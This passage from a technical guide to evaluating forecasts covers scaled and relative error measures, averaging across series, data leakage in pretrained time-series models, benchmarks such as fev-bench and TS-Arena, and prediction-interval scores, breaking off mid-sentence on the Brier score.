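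Exponential smoothing is a stronger baseline. Its simplest form is

new forecast = a × latest value + (1 − a) × previous forecast,

where a lies between 0 and 1. If the previous forecast was 100, the latest value is 110 and a is 0.3, the new forecast is 103. With a = 1 this is the naive forecast, while a small a gives something close to a long-run average, so fitting a to the training data lets the method adapt to the series. Extended versions add a trend and a season. ARIMA models, another standard choice, predict from past values and past errors, usually after differencing.

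Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared popular machine-learning methods with eight traditional statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon on both accuracy measures. Machine-learning forecasters have improved since then, but exponential smoothing and ARIMA still need little compute and are harder to beat than a naive forecast.

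A skill score can also overstate a forecaster's quality if its baseline leaves out an obvious pattern. Suppose a bakery sells about 100 loaves on each weekday and 200 on each weekend day, and sales on the same day of successive weeks differ by 10 loaves on average. On Sunday evening, a developer forecasts the next seven days with an MAE of 15 loaves. The naive forecast repeats Sunday's 200 loaves and is wrong by about 100 on five days and 10 on two, for an MAE of 74. Against that baseline, the developer's forecasts have a skill of 0.80. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats sales from the same day of the previous week, has an MAE of 10, so against it their skill is −0.5.

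Hewamalage and colleagues regularly found such comparisons at leading machine-learning conferences, even in prize-winning papers. They also object to papers that credit ARIMA with handling trends that machine-learning models cannot. ARIMA handles trends by differencing the series first, and a developer can do the same for any other model.

### Relative MAE, MASE and RMSSE

The main relative scores are:

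- relative MAE = (MAE of the forecaster) / (MAE of the baseline), both on the test data
- skill score = 1 − relative MAE
- MASE = (MAE of the forecaster on the test data) / (average absolute step in the training data)
- RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error = √(average squared error on the test data / average squared step in the training data)

The skill score and RMSSE have close variants. A developer can replace the MAE with the RMSE in the first two formulas, and in the other two can replace the change from one value to the next with the change since the same point in the last season. Results with the same name can have different baselines, so a report has to state which one it used.

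*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduced MASE in 2006 and proposed scaled errors as the standard measure. One alternative at the time was to divide each error by the baseline's error for the same period and average the ratios. Hyndman and Koehler point out that such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the baseline's error is sometimes close to zero by chance. In one series from the M3 competition, some neighbouring values were equal, so the naive forecast had zero error and the ratio could not be calculated.

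Relative MAE avoids most of this by averaging the errors before dividing, but it needs several forecasts for each series, and a fixed-origin test at one horizon provides only one. MASE still works in that case because its denominator is an average over the training period, which usually contains many steps.

### A MAPE of 2 per cent and a MASE of 1.1

Suppose a company sells about 1,100 units of a product each week. Its forecaster has an MAE of 22 units on the test data, so the MAPE is about 2 per cent. In the training data, sales changed by an average of 20 units from one week to the next, so the MASE is 22/20, or 1.1.

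The MAPE shows that errors are small compared with sales, which may be all that a warehouse manager needs to know. It gives no hint of whether the forecaster was worth paying for. The MASE shows that the errors were 10 per cent larger than the average weekly change in the training data. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the naive forecast would have done better in the test:

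| Test | MAE of naive forecast in the test | MASE of naive forecast | Relative MAE of forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead, sales as steady as in training | 20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| One week ahead, sales less steady than in training | 25 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Four weeks ahead | 40 | 2.00 | 0.55 |

The forecaster has the same MAPE and the same MASE in every row, but it is less accurate than the naive forecast in the first row and much more accurate in the last. Dividing the forecaster's MASE by the naive forecast's MASE gives the relative MAE, because the training-data divisor cancels out. Anyone who reports a MASE should therefore report the naive forecast's MASE as well.

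### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about MASE is that it makes long-horizon forecasts look bad, because it divides their error by the naive forecast's average one-step error on the training data, and a single step is much easier to predict. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the naive forecast's average error grows with the square root of the horizon. Its MASE is therefore about 2 at four steps, 3.5 at 12 steps and 9.8 at 96 steps, even though no forecaster could do better. So Hyndman and Koehler interpret a MASE of 2 as an average error twice the one-step training error, not as a failure. Developers could instead divide by the naive forecast's training error at the same horizon, but the relative MAE is simpler. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the same-horizon version of MASE is complicated to implement and explain.

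A change in the behaviour of the series can distort MASE too. Suppose a central bank holds an exchange rate nearly fixed during the training period, with average daily steps of 0.1 cents, and then lets it float, with average steps of 1 cent. In the test period, the naive forecast and any equally accurate forecaster will have a MASE of 10, but a relative MAE of 1. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a series that changes abruptly at the forecast origin, where a model has a MASE above 1 even though its test error is smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's.

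Relative MAE has the opposite weakness, since it depends on how well the baseline does in the test. If the baseline is almost perfect, as with the Portuguese electricity meter that repeated last week's values, the ratio becomes very large. For a product that rarely sells, both the naive forecast and the outcomes may be zero throughout a short test, which makes the ratio undefined. Conversely, if the last training value is an outlier, a fixed-origin naive forecast repeats it at every horizon, and the baseline is then so poor that any sensible model looks excellent. A rolling-origin test with many origins reduces these problems. Where the baseline's error is still close to zero, the report should give both errors in original units, leave the series out of any average of ratios, and note the omission.

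Business users may find all these scores hard to read. A MASE of 1.1 is difficult to explain because it compares errors from two different periods. A relative MAE of 0.88 is easier to explain because it means the errors were 12 per cent smaller than if the company had repeated last week's sales. Managers may also want to know how often a forecast misses by enough to cause trouble, such as more than 50 units, and a report can give that share for both the forecaster and the baseline.

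### Averaging over many series

For a company with hundreds of products, the geometric mean is a better single summary of the relative MAEs than the arithmetic mean, which is biased. Suppose a model's relative MAE is 0.5 on one product and 2 on another. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model's errors appear to be 25 per cent larger than the baseline's. If the model and the baseline swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is still 1.25, and the baseline appears to be 25 per cent worse. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1 in both cases.

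Davydenko and Fildes (2013) criticise MASE for this reason in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010) had already shown, in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, that an average MASE over many series is an arithmetic mean of relative MAEs whose baseline errors come from the training data. Comparing this average with 1 makes the baseline look too good, and a few series with very small baseline errors can dominate the average. Comparing it with the naive forecast's own average MASE treats the two methods alike, but those few series can still dominate.

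Davydenko and Fildes recommend the weighted geometric mean

exp(sum of n × ln(relative MAE) / sum of n),

where n is the number of forecasts for each series. They used it to find out whether managers improved their company's demand forecasts by adjusting them. The data came from a European maker of household and personal care products and covered 412 products and 6,882 monthly forecasts, of which managers had adjusted 69 per cent. The geometric mean showed that the adjustments reduced errors on average. The median absolute percentage error agreed, but the MAPE indicated that the adjustments did harm, even without its most extreme values.

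A third way to summarise the results is the win rate, the share of series on which a model beats the baseline. Here is how three imaginary models would compare on five series:

| Model | Relative MAE on each series | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 4.00 | 1.52 | 1.21 | 80% |
| B | 0.20, 1.10, 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 20% |
| C | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 1.05, 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 60% |

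A different model comes first on each summary. Model A has the highest win rate, but its errors on the fifth series are four times the baseline's. The win rate would be the same if they were 40 times the baseline's. Hyndman and Koehler left win rates and rankings out of their comparison because neither shows the size of the errors. Model B has the best geometric mean because of one series. If its relative MAE on that series fell from 0.20 to 0.001, its geometric mean would drop to 0.27, although it would still lose on the other four.

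Most users would probably choose C, which has large gains and small losses. Readers can see this only if the report gives the geometric mean, the win rate and the worst results. Hewamalage and colleagues cite similar advice to use several summaries of the same errors, because conflicting results indicate that some series are unusual.

### Estimating how predictable each case was

Comparing a model with a baseline partly adjusts for difficulty, because a turbulent week raises both errors. But if both do badly, the ratio of their errors can't show whether the week was unpredictable or both missed a usable pattern. *Beyond Model Ranking*, a paper by Feng, Yuan and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to distinguish these two cases.

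The method compares the history a model received with the values that followed. It subtracts the mean from each of these windows and splits what remains into waves of different frequencies. For each frequency, it calculates the squared coherence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the waves in the two windows are related, regardless of any delay between them. For example, a sine wave and the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle have an ordinary correlation of zero but a coherence of 1, because each can be calculated from the other.

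If P is the variance of the later window at a given frequency and c is the squared coherence, then

reference error = (difference between the windows' means)² + sum of P × (1 − c) over all frequencies

predictability = 1 − (reference error) / (variance of the later window), or zero if this is negative.

Suppose electricity demand has a variance of 4 in the later window. A daily cycle with a squared coherence of 0.9 contributes 3 of this, and faster fluctuations with a squared coherence of 0.2 contribute the other 1. If the means differ by 0.5, the reference error is 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.35, and predictability is 0.66.

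Feng and colleagues tested five forecasting models on eight public datasets. The correlation between the reference error and a model's actual squared error was typically about 0.8 or higher. In forecasts of 96 steps, average predictability was 0.75 for electricity use but only 0.35 for weather.

Sorting test cases by predictability can reveal differences between models that an average hides. On ETTh1, one of the electricity-transformer datasets, all five models had a mean squared error between 0.38 and 0.39 at 96 steps. On one of its variables, the neural network TimesNet had lower errors than the linear model DLinear in the least predictable cases, but DLinear did as well or better in the most predictable ones. A user whose data are mostly predictable might therefore prefer the simpler model.

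Part of the high correlation is built in, because the reference error contains the variance of the later window and the shift in its mean, both of which tend to raise any forecaster's squared error. The calculation also needs the actual outcomes, so a user can explain errors with it afterwards but can't use it to anticipate them when the forecast is made.

The reference error is not a true minimum either, although the paper calls it a lower bound. It applies to linear methods that see only one window and assume stable behaviour, whereas a trained model has learned from the whole training set. On road traffic at 96 steps, the iTransformer model had an error of 0.394, below the reference error of 0.803. The reference error can also fail to account for nonlinear patterns. On an artificial series built from powers of a cosine wave, estimated predictability was 0.13 with only the wave as input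 and 0.99 after the researchers added the right powers.

The paper also uses coherence to judge forecasts, dividing the variance that a forecast accounts for by the variance that the history could account for linearly. A ratio below 1 suggests that the model missed a usable pattern. But coherence ignores delays, so a forecast that reproduces a cycle several hours late can still score well. These diagnostics therefore supplement the relative MAE rather than replace it.

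### Matching the score to the forecast and its use

Like MAE, MASE and relative MAE reward forecasts of the median, while RMSSE and relative RMSE reward forecasts of the mean. For the lognormal outcome discussed under MAPE, a forecaster who reports the mean would score 12 per cent worse on relative MAE than one who reports the median, although both know the same about the outcome. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers give a new model an unfair advantage in this way, by training it to minimise absolute errors and its rivals to minimise squared errors, then scoring them all by MAE.

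Whether to forecast the mean or the median should depend on the decision the forecast is for. A shop that adds up its daily forecasts to order a month's stock needs means, because daily means add up to the monthly mean and medians generally don't add up this way. For products that rarely sell, MASE and WAPE favour a constant forecast of zero, but RMSSE, which the M5 retail sales competition used, does not have this problem. If the cost of a miss depends only on its size, not its direction, the median and the MAE are the better choice.

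Some errors also matter more than others. In its sales-forecasting contest, Walmart gave holiday weeks five times the weight of ordinary weeks. A baseline's error needs the same weights as the forecaster's, or the relative score will compare two different measures.

Even a well-matched score is only a proxy for the value of the decision the forecast informs. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of the M5 data in which simple methods could outperform sophisticated machine-learning models when judged by the resulting inventories.

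### How often the choice changes the winner

With enough series, the choice of score may matter less than these examples suggest. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), a large empirical study, compared the average rankings of forecasting methods under the most common measures. The rankings differed only slightly, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the study also found that training a model on one measure and scoring it with another had an insignificant effect on accuracy.

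Those results concern average ranks, which limit the influence of extreme errors, and extreme errors are a major reason measures disagree. The results are less reassuring for someone with few series, many zero values or two methods of similar accuracy. Davydenko and Fildes had thousands of forecasts, but their measures still led to opposite conclusions about the managers' adjustments because months with low demand produced huge percentage errors. Developers can check their own case by ranking the models with an absolute and a squared score and with more than one kind of average. If the winner changes, it is worth examining the series that caused the change before choosing a model.

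## How should pretrained forecasters be tested?

Relative scores are fair only if the forecaster has not already seen the outcomes, which is hard to establish for a pretrained forecaster. These models, also called time-series foundation models, learn once from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. A retailer can give one two years of sales and get a forecast for next month within seconds. Examples include Moirai, TiRex, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. On public benchmarks, the best of them are much more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast and standard statistical methods. Pretrained models also lead on data from after their release, so leakage of test outcomes into their training data cannot fully explain their advantage.

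### Why a chronological split is not enough

The developer of a conventional model controls its training data, so holding back the last year of a series keeps that year out of training. With a pretrained forecaster, someone else chose the training data, often from the same public archives that supply the test series. An evaluator might give the model only the values up to June 2014 and ask it to forecast the rest of the year, but the model has already trained on those later values if its training data included the whole series.

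In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) call it direct leakage when the training collection includes the test series. In indirect leakage, the collection includes a correlated series covering the same months, but not the test series itself.

To find out how common direct leakage might be, they traced the data behind 22 published models. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and its revised version covers models published up to January 2026. Only 6 per cent of the 401 datasets, or about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models, so only those could support a clean comparison of all 22. The other datasets include one of Australian electricity demand, which was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and Timer, while the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used it to test forecasts of supposedly unseen series.

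Checking for overlap by dataset name is unreliable. Elecdemand is part of that same Australian dataset with the values divided by 1,000, and one set of electricity records appears under at least three names.

### Indirect leakage and the pandemic

In early 2020, share indices fell together around the world. A model trained on the German DAX index up to the end of 2020 has learned the timing and shape of that crash. This gives it an advantage in forecasting the American S&P 500 for those months, even if that index was not in its training data.

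Meyer and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on two versions of a collection of 484 series. The collection included seven share indices, which ended in December 2019 in one version and December 2020 in the other. Neither version included the S&P 500. Over ten pairs of training runs, the model with the later data had an average error of 190 index points up to the start of May 2020, compared with 217 for the other model. It did better in eight of the ten pairs. For the rest of the test period, the two models had almost the same error.

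This was only one index and one crash, and the leak was unusually strong because one of the seven training indices was the Dow Jones, whose companies are nearly all in the S&P 500 as well. Rodrigo and Ortiz, cited by Meyer and colleagues, found a larger effect in an experiment with public transport in Madrid. Training on bus, road and train traffic from the test months cut the error of metro forecasts from 439 to 248, although the training set contained no metro data. These series were also highly correlated. The effect in a collection of millions of mostly unrelated series is still unknown.

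### Why low error does not prove memorisation

*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that error alone is an unreliable sign of leakage. A model can have a very low error on a smooth or strongly seasonal series it has never seen, and it may still do badly on a noisy series from its own training data.

Researchers tried to detect which datasets had leaked into the training data of six pretrained models, and checked the results against the models' documentation. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Detection based only on a model's error scored 0.044.

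Their own method trains the model briefly on the suspect dataset. If the model has seen the data before, its error should fall quickly with little change to its internal weights. Easy data can have the same effect, so the method also trains four reference models that were not pretrained on time series, including one pretrained on photographs. It flags a dataset if the tested model adapts unusually efficiently compared with these four. This raised the coefficient to 0.125 and the balanced accuracy to 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50, but these results are still too weak to settle whether a particular model has seen a particular dataset.

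### How much leakage improves a score

A model that has seen the test data may benefit only slightly. Aksu and colleagues compared a version of Moirai that had seen some of the test data with one that had not. Meyer and colleagues summarize the results as showing that leakage lowered the MAPE by 8 percentage points at short horizons and 29 at long ones, and by an average of 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. These averages are rough because the table behind them lists the same six pairs of scores for two different traffic datasets. The two versions were also trained on different collections of data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

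In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found no benefit from contamination for Chronos on daily rainfall. They compared its forecasts for American rain gauges whose records were in its training files with its forecasts for other gauges in the same network and years. They also compared the first group's test windows with the training files value by value, and 299 of 300 matched exactly.

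Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges from its training data than on the other group. Five models from other families also did worse on those gauges, although their published training data include neither group, which suggests that those gauges are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put the upper limit on any advantage from leakage at 5 to 6 per cent of the model's loss, a measure of how much probability it gave to the actual outcomes. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5 per cent or more.

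MASE could not be used for this because about 73 per cent of days were dry. The median forecast was therefore zero most of the time, and models of very different sizes had exactly the same MASE on at least 97 per cent of windows.

Yang and colleagues then continued training several models on data with inserted copies of particular rainfall windows. Chronos's forecasts of a window improved measurably only after 8 to 20 exposures to it, and TimesFM's after about ten. Chronos's original pretraining would have included each day of the rainfall records about once, and a complete test window almost never. TimesFM's forecasts also improved after training on near-copies of the window and on mixtures of it with other series, so indirect leakage is a greater concern for TimesFM.

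The smallest Moirai model showed no memorisation even after 320 exposures. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Aksu and colleagues, whose small model also gained little. Their large model gained the most, but Yang and colleagues could not train that size stably. The effect of leakage seems to depend on the model, its size and how many times it is trained on the data, so the small effect for Chronos on rainfall does not mean the effect is small for other models.

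The rainfall study also shows a problem with comparing a model's scores on data from before and after its release. Chronos did better on rainfall from 2024 onwards, which cannot have been in its training data, than on rainfall from 2010 to 2014 at the same type of gauge. The difference was about twice the gap the study was meant to explain, and it arose because the later rainfall had a different pattern. New data are useful for comparing several models over the same period, but a change in one model's score between periods doesn't measure leakage.

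### fev-bench

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) built *fev-bench* to compare pretrained models with older methods on realistic problems. It has 100 forecasting tasks from 96 public datasets, covering energy, retail, cloud computing, economics, health, transport and nature. Forty-six tasks include covariates, which are additional data such as promotions or the weather. Forecast horizons suit the application, for example a week of hourly electricity demand.

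Each task uses between one and 20 forecast origins, with more for datasets with few series. Point forecasts are scored with MASE, and forecasts of the range of outcomes are scored with a scaled quantile loss, which extends MASE to nine points of the forecast distribution. The baseline for both is the seasonal naive forecast.

A model's skill score is one minus the geometric mean of its errors relative to this baseline over all tasks. Relative errors below 0.01 or above 100 count as 0.01 or 100, to limit the influence of extreme results. When a model fails to produce a forecast, it receives the baseline's score.

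The win rate here compares a model with all its competitors, not only with the baseline. It is the chance that the model has a lower error than a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win. Adding a weak competitor therefore raises the win rate of every model that beats it.

The benchmark also gives 95 per cent intervals for the difference between any two models. It computes them by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing a new set of 100 tasks from the original ones. If the interval for a pairwise skill score includes zero, a different selection of tasks might have reversed the result.

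The benchmark requires developers to report which of its datasets their model was trained on, even if the model was trained only on the earlier part of a series and is tested on the later part. It then replaces the model's results on those tasks with the results of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model that was trained on none of the datasets. Dropping the tasks for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission, and dropping them for only one model would mean its average was not comparable with the others.

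The drawback is that part of a model's score may come from Chronos-Bolt. The replacement affects 28 per cent of tasks for Moirai-2.0 and 10 per cent for TimesFM-2.5, but it doesn't seem to determine the ranking. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and removed the ten tasks that any other model had seen, the others stayed in the same order.

The system relies on honest and complete reports. It also does not count exposure to the same data at a different frequency, such as daily totals of an hourly test series. Meyer and colleagues would treat that as indirect leakage, because both versions contain the same trends and shocks.

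### How much better are the best models?

These are the main results for a selection of the models:

| Model | Skill, point forecasts | Skill, probabilistic forecasts | Win rate, point forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5% | 47.3% | 87.2% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 30.2% | 42.2% | 76.1% |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 30.0% | 42.6% | 77.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 26.5% | 38.9% | 61.3% |
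| CatBoost (trained on each task) | 23.7% | 23.0% | 52.4% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (trained on each task) | 20.5% | 32.2% | 45.7% |
| Statistical ensemble | 16.4% | 20.7% | 47.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |

Chronos-2's point forecasts had errors 35.5 per cent smaller on average than those of the seasonal naive forecast. The statistical ensemble, which combines several classical models, is a harder test. Chronos-2's errors were about 23 per cent smaller than the ensemble's (average relative errors of 0.645 and 0.836). For probabilistic forecasts, the reduction was 34 per cent. These large gains reverse the 2018 finding by Makridakis and colleagues that statistical methods beat machine learning at every horizon.

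Chronos-2 also ran faster, taking a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series on a graphics processor, while the statistical ensemble took 147 seconds. The intervals show a statistically significant lead for Chronos-2 over the other models on probabilistic forecasts, but no clear difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5.

Some of Chronos-2's lead comes from its ability to use covariates. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its probabilistic skill was 47.0 per cent with them and 40.9 per cent without. This helps a retailer that knows its promotions in advance, but not someone who has only the series' past values.

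The benchmark's developers include the lead developers of Chronos-2, so results from other groups matter. *It's TIME* describes TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were again the best three of 12 pretrained models. *Toto 2.0* (2026) has since reported that three versions of a newer model, also called Toto 2.0, rank ahead of Chronos-2 and take the top three places on every TIME measure. The largest version scores 0.532 for probabilistic forecasts, on a scale where the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.

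Li and colleagues audited 300 pairings of a model with a TIME dataset and classified 97 per cent as clean. This is weak evidence against leakage, because they set the threshold to avoid false accusations, so the audit may miss many real leaks. A dataset that is new to benchmarks can also contain old observations, and later models can train on TIME once it is public.

TIME's screening may make the models look more useful than they would be on unselected data, because it flagged series for removal if they resembled white noise or were nearly constant. Such series are common in business, and no model can do much better than a simple forecast on the noisy ones. TIME also reports that models often predict an almost flat line for highly variable series and can still get a good MASE, so it recommends looking at plots as well as scores.

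A pretrained model can still lose to a simple forecast on some series. Cheung's adapted TimesFM predicted the direction of share prices less accurately than a rule that always predicts a rise, and fev-bench has no category for financial markets. The large average gains come from energy use, shop sales and similar series, which have more patterns to learn than share prices do.

### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

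Live testing removes both kinds of leakage. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes a platform that publishes the latest data for a series, then accepts forecasts during a short window that closes before the next value exists. For one set of electricity prices, the window is open from 14:00 to 14:14 each day. The platform scores the forecasts when the actual values arrive. It also keeps earlier versions of revised data, so researchers can check what data a model could have used at the forecast origin.

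TS-Arena began with 186 energy series in 14 daily challenges, with forecasts one or three days ahead. Its 2025 results come from a simulation of these challenges on past data, not from forecasts registered live. To limit leakage, each model was supposed to enter only after its release. The round counts don't quite fit this rule. The results list 1,488 rounds for Chronos-2, but 14 challenges a day from its release on 17 October to the end of the year make only 1,064.

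Chronos-Bolt was released in November 2024, so its training data could not have included anything from 2025. Its base version had an average MASE of 0.723 that year, 26 per cent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.975 over almost the same rounds. Chronos-Bolt's reduction on fev-bench was similar, at 26.5 per cent, although the tasks differ. TiRex had the lowest average MASE, at 0.682, and Chronos-2 had 0.732, but these averages cover different parts of the year.

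To compare models that entered at different times, TS-Arena also gives each one an Elo rating, as in chess, based only on rounds in which both opponents took part. Chronos-2 ranked first with 1,289 and TiRex second with 1,270, with widely overlapping intervals. The seasonal naive forecast scored 922, above both versions of VisionTS++, a pretrained model adapted from image processing, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee skill. The challenges leave out electricity generated from coal and gas, which is irregular and depends on outside factors, so the results don't cover some of the hardest energy series.

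Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, run a live test on activity in 400 popular software projects on GitHub, such as the number of new issues or code changes. In an early snapshot from February 2026, four pretrained models took the top four places. The benchmark divides each error by that of a forecast of zero:

| Model | Median relative MASE | Median relative probabilistic score |
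|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| TiRex | 0.76 | 2.27 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.79 | 2.34 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| Dynamic Optimised Theta (statistical) | 1.52 | 2.49 |

By MASE, only the pretrained models typically beat a constant forecast of zero. By the probabilistic score, none of them did, presumably because many of the series contain long runs of zeros. The ranking therefore shows that the pretrained models were the best of the group, but not that their forecasts were good. The snapshot covers only a few weeks of hourly, daily and weekly forecasts, and Garza and colleagues expect the ranking to change.

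Testing on data from after a model's release is easier than live testing, but it gives a weaker guarantee. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, uses both methods and keeps them separate. Its main test covers hours after the models' release, but the researchers produced the forecasts once the outcomes were known. The models cannot have trained on those hours, though an evaluator who knows the outcomes could still choose settings or test dates that favour one model. In the live test, a scheduled job issues a 96-hour forecast a few hours after midnight each day, when most of those hours are still in the future.

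### Choosing a test

Public benchmarks are the best place to develop a model because anyone can repeat the test, see which series the model forecast badly and find out why. But developers can train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

Competition organisers can instead keep the test data secret. Shchur and colleagues object that developers then can't see a model's errors on individual series, and that organisers have to limit submissions to stop entrants from learning the answers by trial and error. Secrecy also doesn't prevent indirect leakage.

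Live tests solve both problems but take time. A test of day-ahead electricity forecasts can produce hundreds of results in a year, while a single 12-month sales forecast takes a year to score. Live data are also easier to get from electricity grids and websites than from hospitals or shops. And a test run during a quiet year doesn't show how well a model would forecast in a crisis.

Meyer and colleagues propose starting the test period after the latest training data of any model in the comparison, a rule that also works for past data. A company choosing a forecaster can often follow it. The company can use public benchmarks to select two or three candidates, then test them on its own sales from the months since the newest candidate was released, alongside the seasonal naive forecast and a statistical model. If those months are too few to show which candidate is best, the company can save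 each model's forecasts as they are made and compare the models again later.

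## How should uncertainty be reported?

A company that has tested two forecasters on a few months of sales doesn't know how far next week's sales may end up from a forecast of 500 units. It also doesn't know whether the forecaster with the lower error was better or just luckier. A single MAE or skill score doesn't measure either uncertainty. Prediction intervals, and scores that check them, show how far off each forecast may be, while significance tests and confidence intervals show how strongly the results support one forecaster over the other.

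### Coverage and width

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A 90 per cent interval usually runs from the 5 per cent quantile (the value the outcome has a 5 per cent chance of falling below) to the 95 per cent quantile. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If 90 per cent intervals cover about 90 per cent of outcomes, they are well calibrated.

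The naive forecast can have intervals too. On a random walk whose steps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the 90 per cent interval h steps ahead is

last value ± 1.645 × s × √h.

If a share's daily price changes are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2, a random-walk forecast has a 90% interval of ±$3.29 one day ahead and ±$6.58 four days ahead. A more elaborate forecaster's intervals should improve on these.

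The coverage found in a test is an estimate. With n independent forecasts and a true coverage of c, its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/n). For 90 per cent intervals and 100 forecasts, this is 3 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 85 per cent does not prove that the true coverage is below 90 per cent. With 20 forecasts, the standard error is 6.7 points.

Coverage doesn't measure how useful the intervals are. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90 per cent coverage by giving an interval wide enough to contain any plausible value on nine days out of ten and an impossible one, such as negative sales, on the tenth. A report should therefore also include the average width, since narrower intervals are more useful if their coverage is right.

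Correct average coverage can also hide low coverage in turbulent periods. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 5 units on calm days and 20 on turbulent days, and both kinds of day are equally common. An interval of ±25.6 units covers nearly every outcome on calm days and 80 per cent on turbulent days, which averages 90 per cent. Evaluators can detect this problem by calculating coverage separately for each horizon and for calm and turbulent periods. They should form these groups from information available at the forecast origin, because even the best possible intervals will often miss on days picked for their extreme outcomes.

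### Quantile loss and the CRPS

Several scores combine calibration and width in one number. The quantile loss does this for a single quantile. If f is the forecast of the quantile at level q, and y is the outcome, then

quantile loss = q × (y − f) if y is above f, and (1 − q) × (f − y) if y is below f.

Suppose the forecast of the 95 per cent quantile of grid load is 120 megawatts. An outcome of 130 gives a loss of 9.5, while an outcome of 110 gives 0.5. Raising the forecast slightly increases the loss by 0.05 per megawatt if the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by 0.95 per megawatt if the outcome is above. On average, these changes cancel out when the outcome is below the forecast 95 per cent of the time, so the true quantile has the lowest expected loss.

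Adding the quantile losses at both ends of an interval and multiplying by 2/a, where a is the probability left outside, gives the interval score:

interval score = width + (2/a) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside).

For a 90 per cent interval, a is 0.1, so each megawatt by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 megawatts of extra width. The weighted interval score used for the COVID-19 forecasts combines such scores for several intervals.

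The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast distribution. If x and x′ are independent draws from that distribution, then

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, is the average distance between draws from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. The first term alone would be lowest for a forecast that put all its probability on one value, so subtracting the second offsets this by lowering the score of forecasts with more spread. Suppose a forecaster considers 90, 100 and 110 megawatts equally likely, and the outcome is 105. The distances to the outcome are 15, 5 and 5, which average 8.33. The nine possible pairs of draws differ by 8.89 on average. The CRPS is therefore 8.33 − 4.44, or 3.89 megawatts, whereas a point forecast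 of 100 would have scored 5. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so distributions and point forecasts can be compared on the same scale. The CRPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1, which is why many benchmarks approximate it with a few quantiles.

### Equal RMSE, unequal intervals

Suppose two forecasters issue the same point forecasts of grid load, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. Both have an RMSE of 10. One gives 90 per cent intervals of ±16.4 megawatts, which cover 90 per cent of outcomes. The other gives ±8.4, which cover only 60 per cent. The table adds a third forecaster whose intervals are too wide, and the CRPS column assumes that all three state normal distributions:

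| "90 per cent" intervals | RMSE | Coverage | Width | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±16.4 (calibrated) | 10 | 90% | 32.9 | 41.3 | 5.64 |
| ±8.4 (too narrow) | 10 | 60% | 16.8 | 61.5 | 6.08 |
| ±25.8 (too wide) | 10 | 99% | 51.5 | 52.1 | 5.99 |

A grid operator who keeps enough reserve to meet load up to the top of the interval will run short in about 50 of every 1,000 hours with the calibrated forecaster and 200 with the overconfident one. The RMSE does not show this difference. The interval score is 49 per cent worse for the overconfident forecaster's narrow intervals, but the CRPS is only 8 per cent worse because it also covers the middle of the distribution, where miscalibration has less effect on the score. Anyone concerned mainly with shortages should therefore evaluate the upper quantiles separately.

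This fault is easy to correct if it stays the same over time. The developer would find on a validation period that the intervals need to be about 1.95 times as wide, and could then widen all later intervals by that factor.

### Why proper scores reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p but states r. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), has an expected value of

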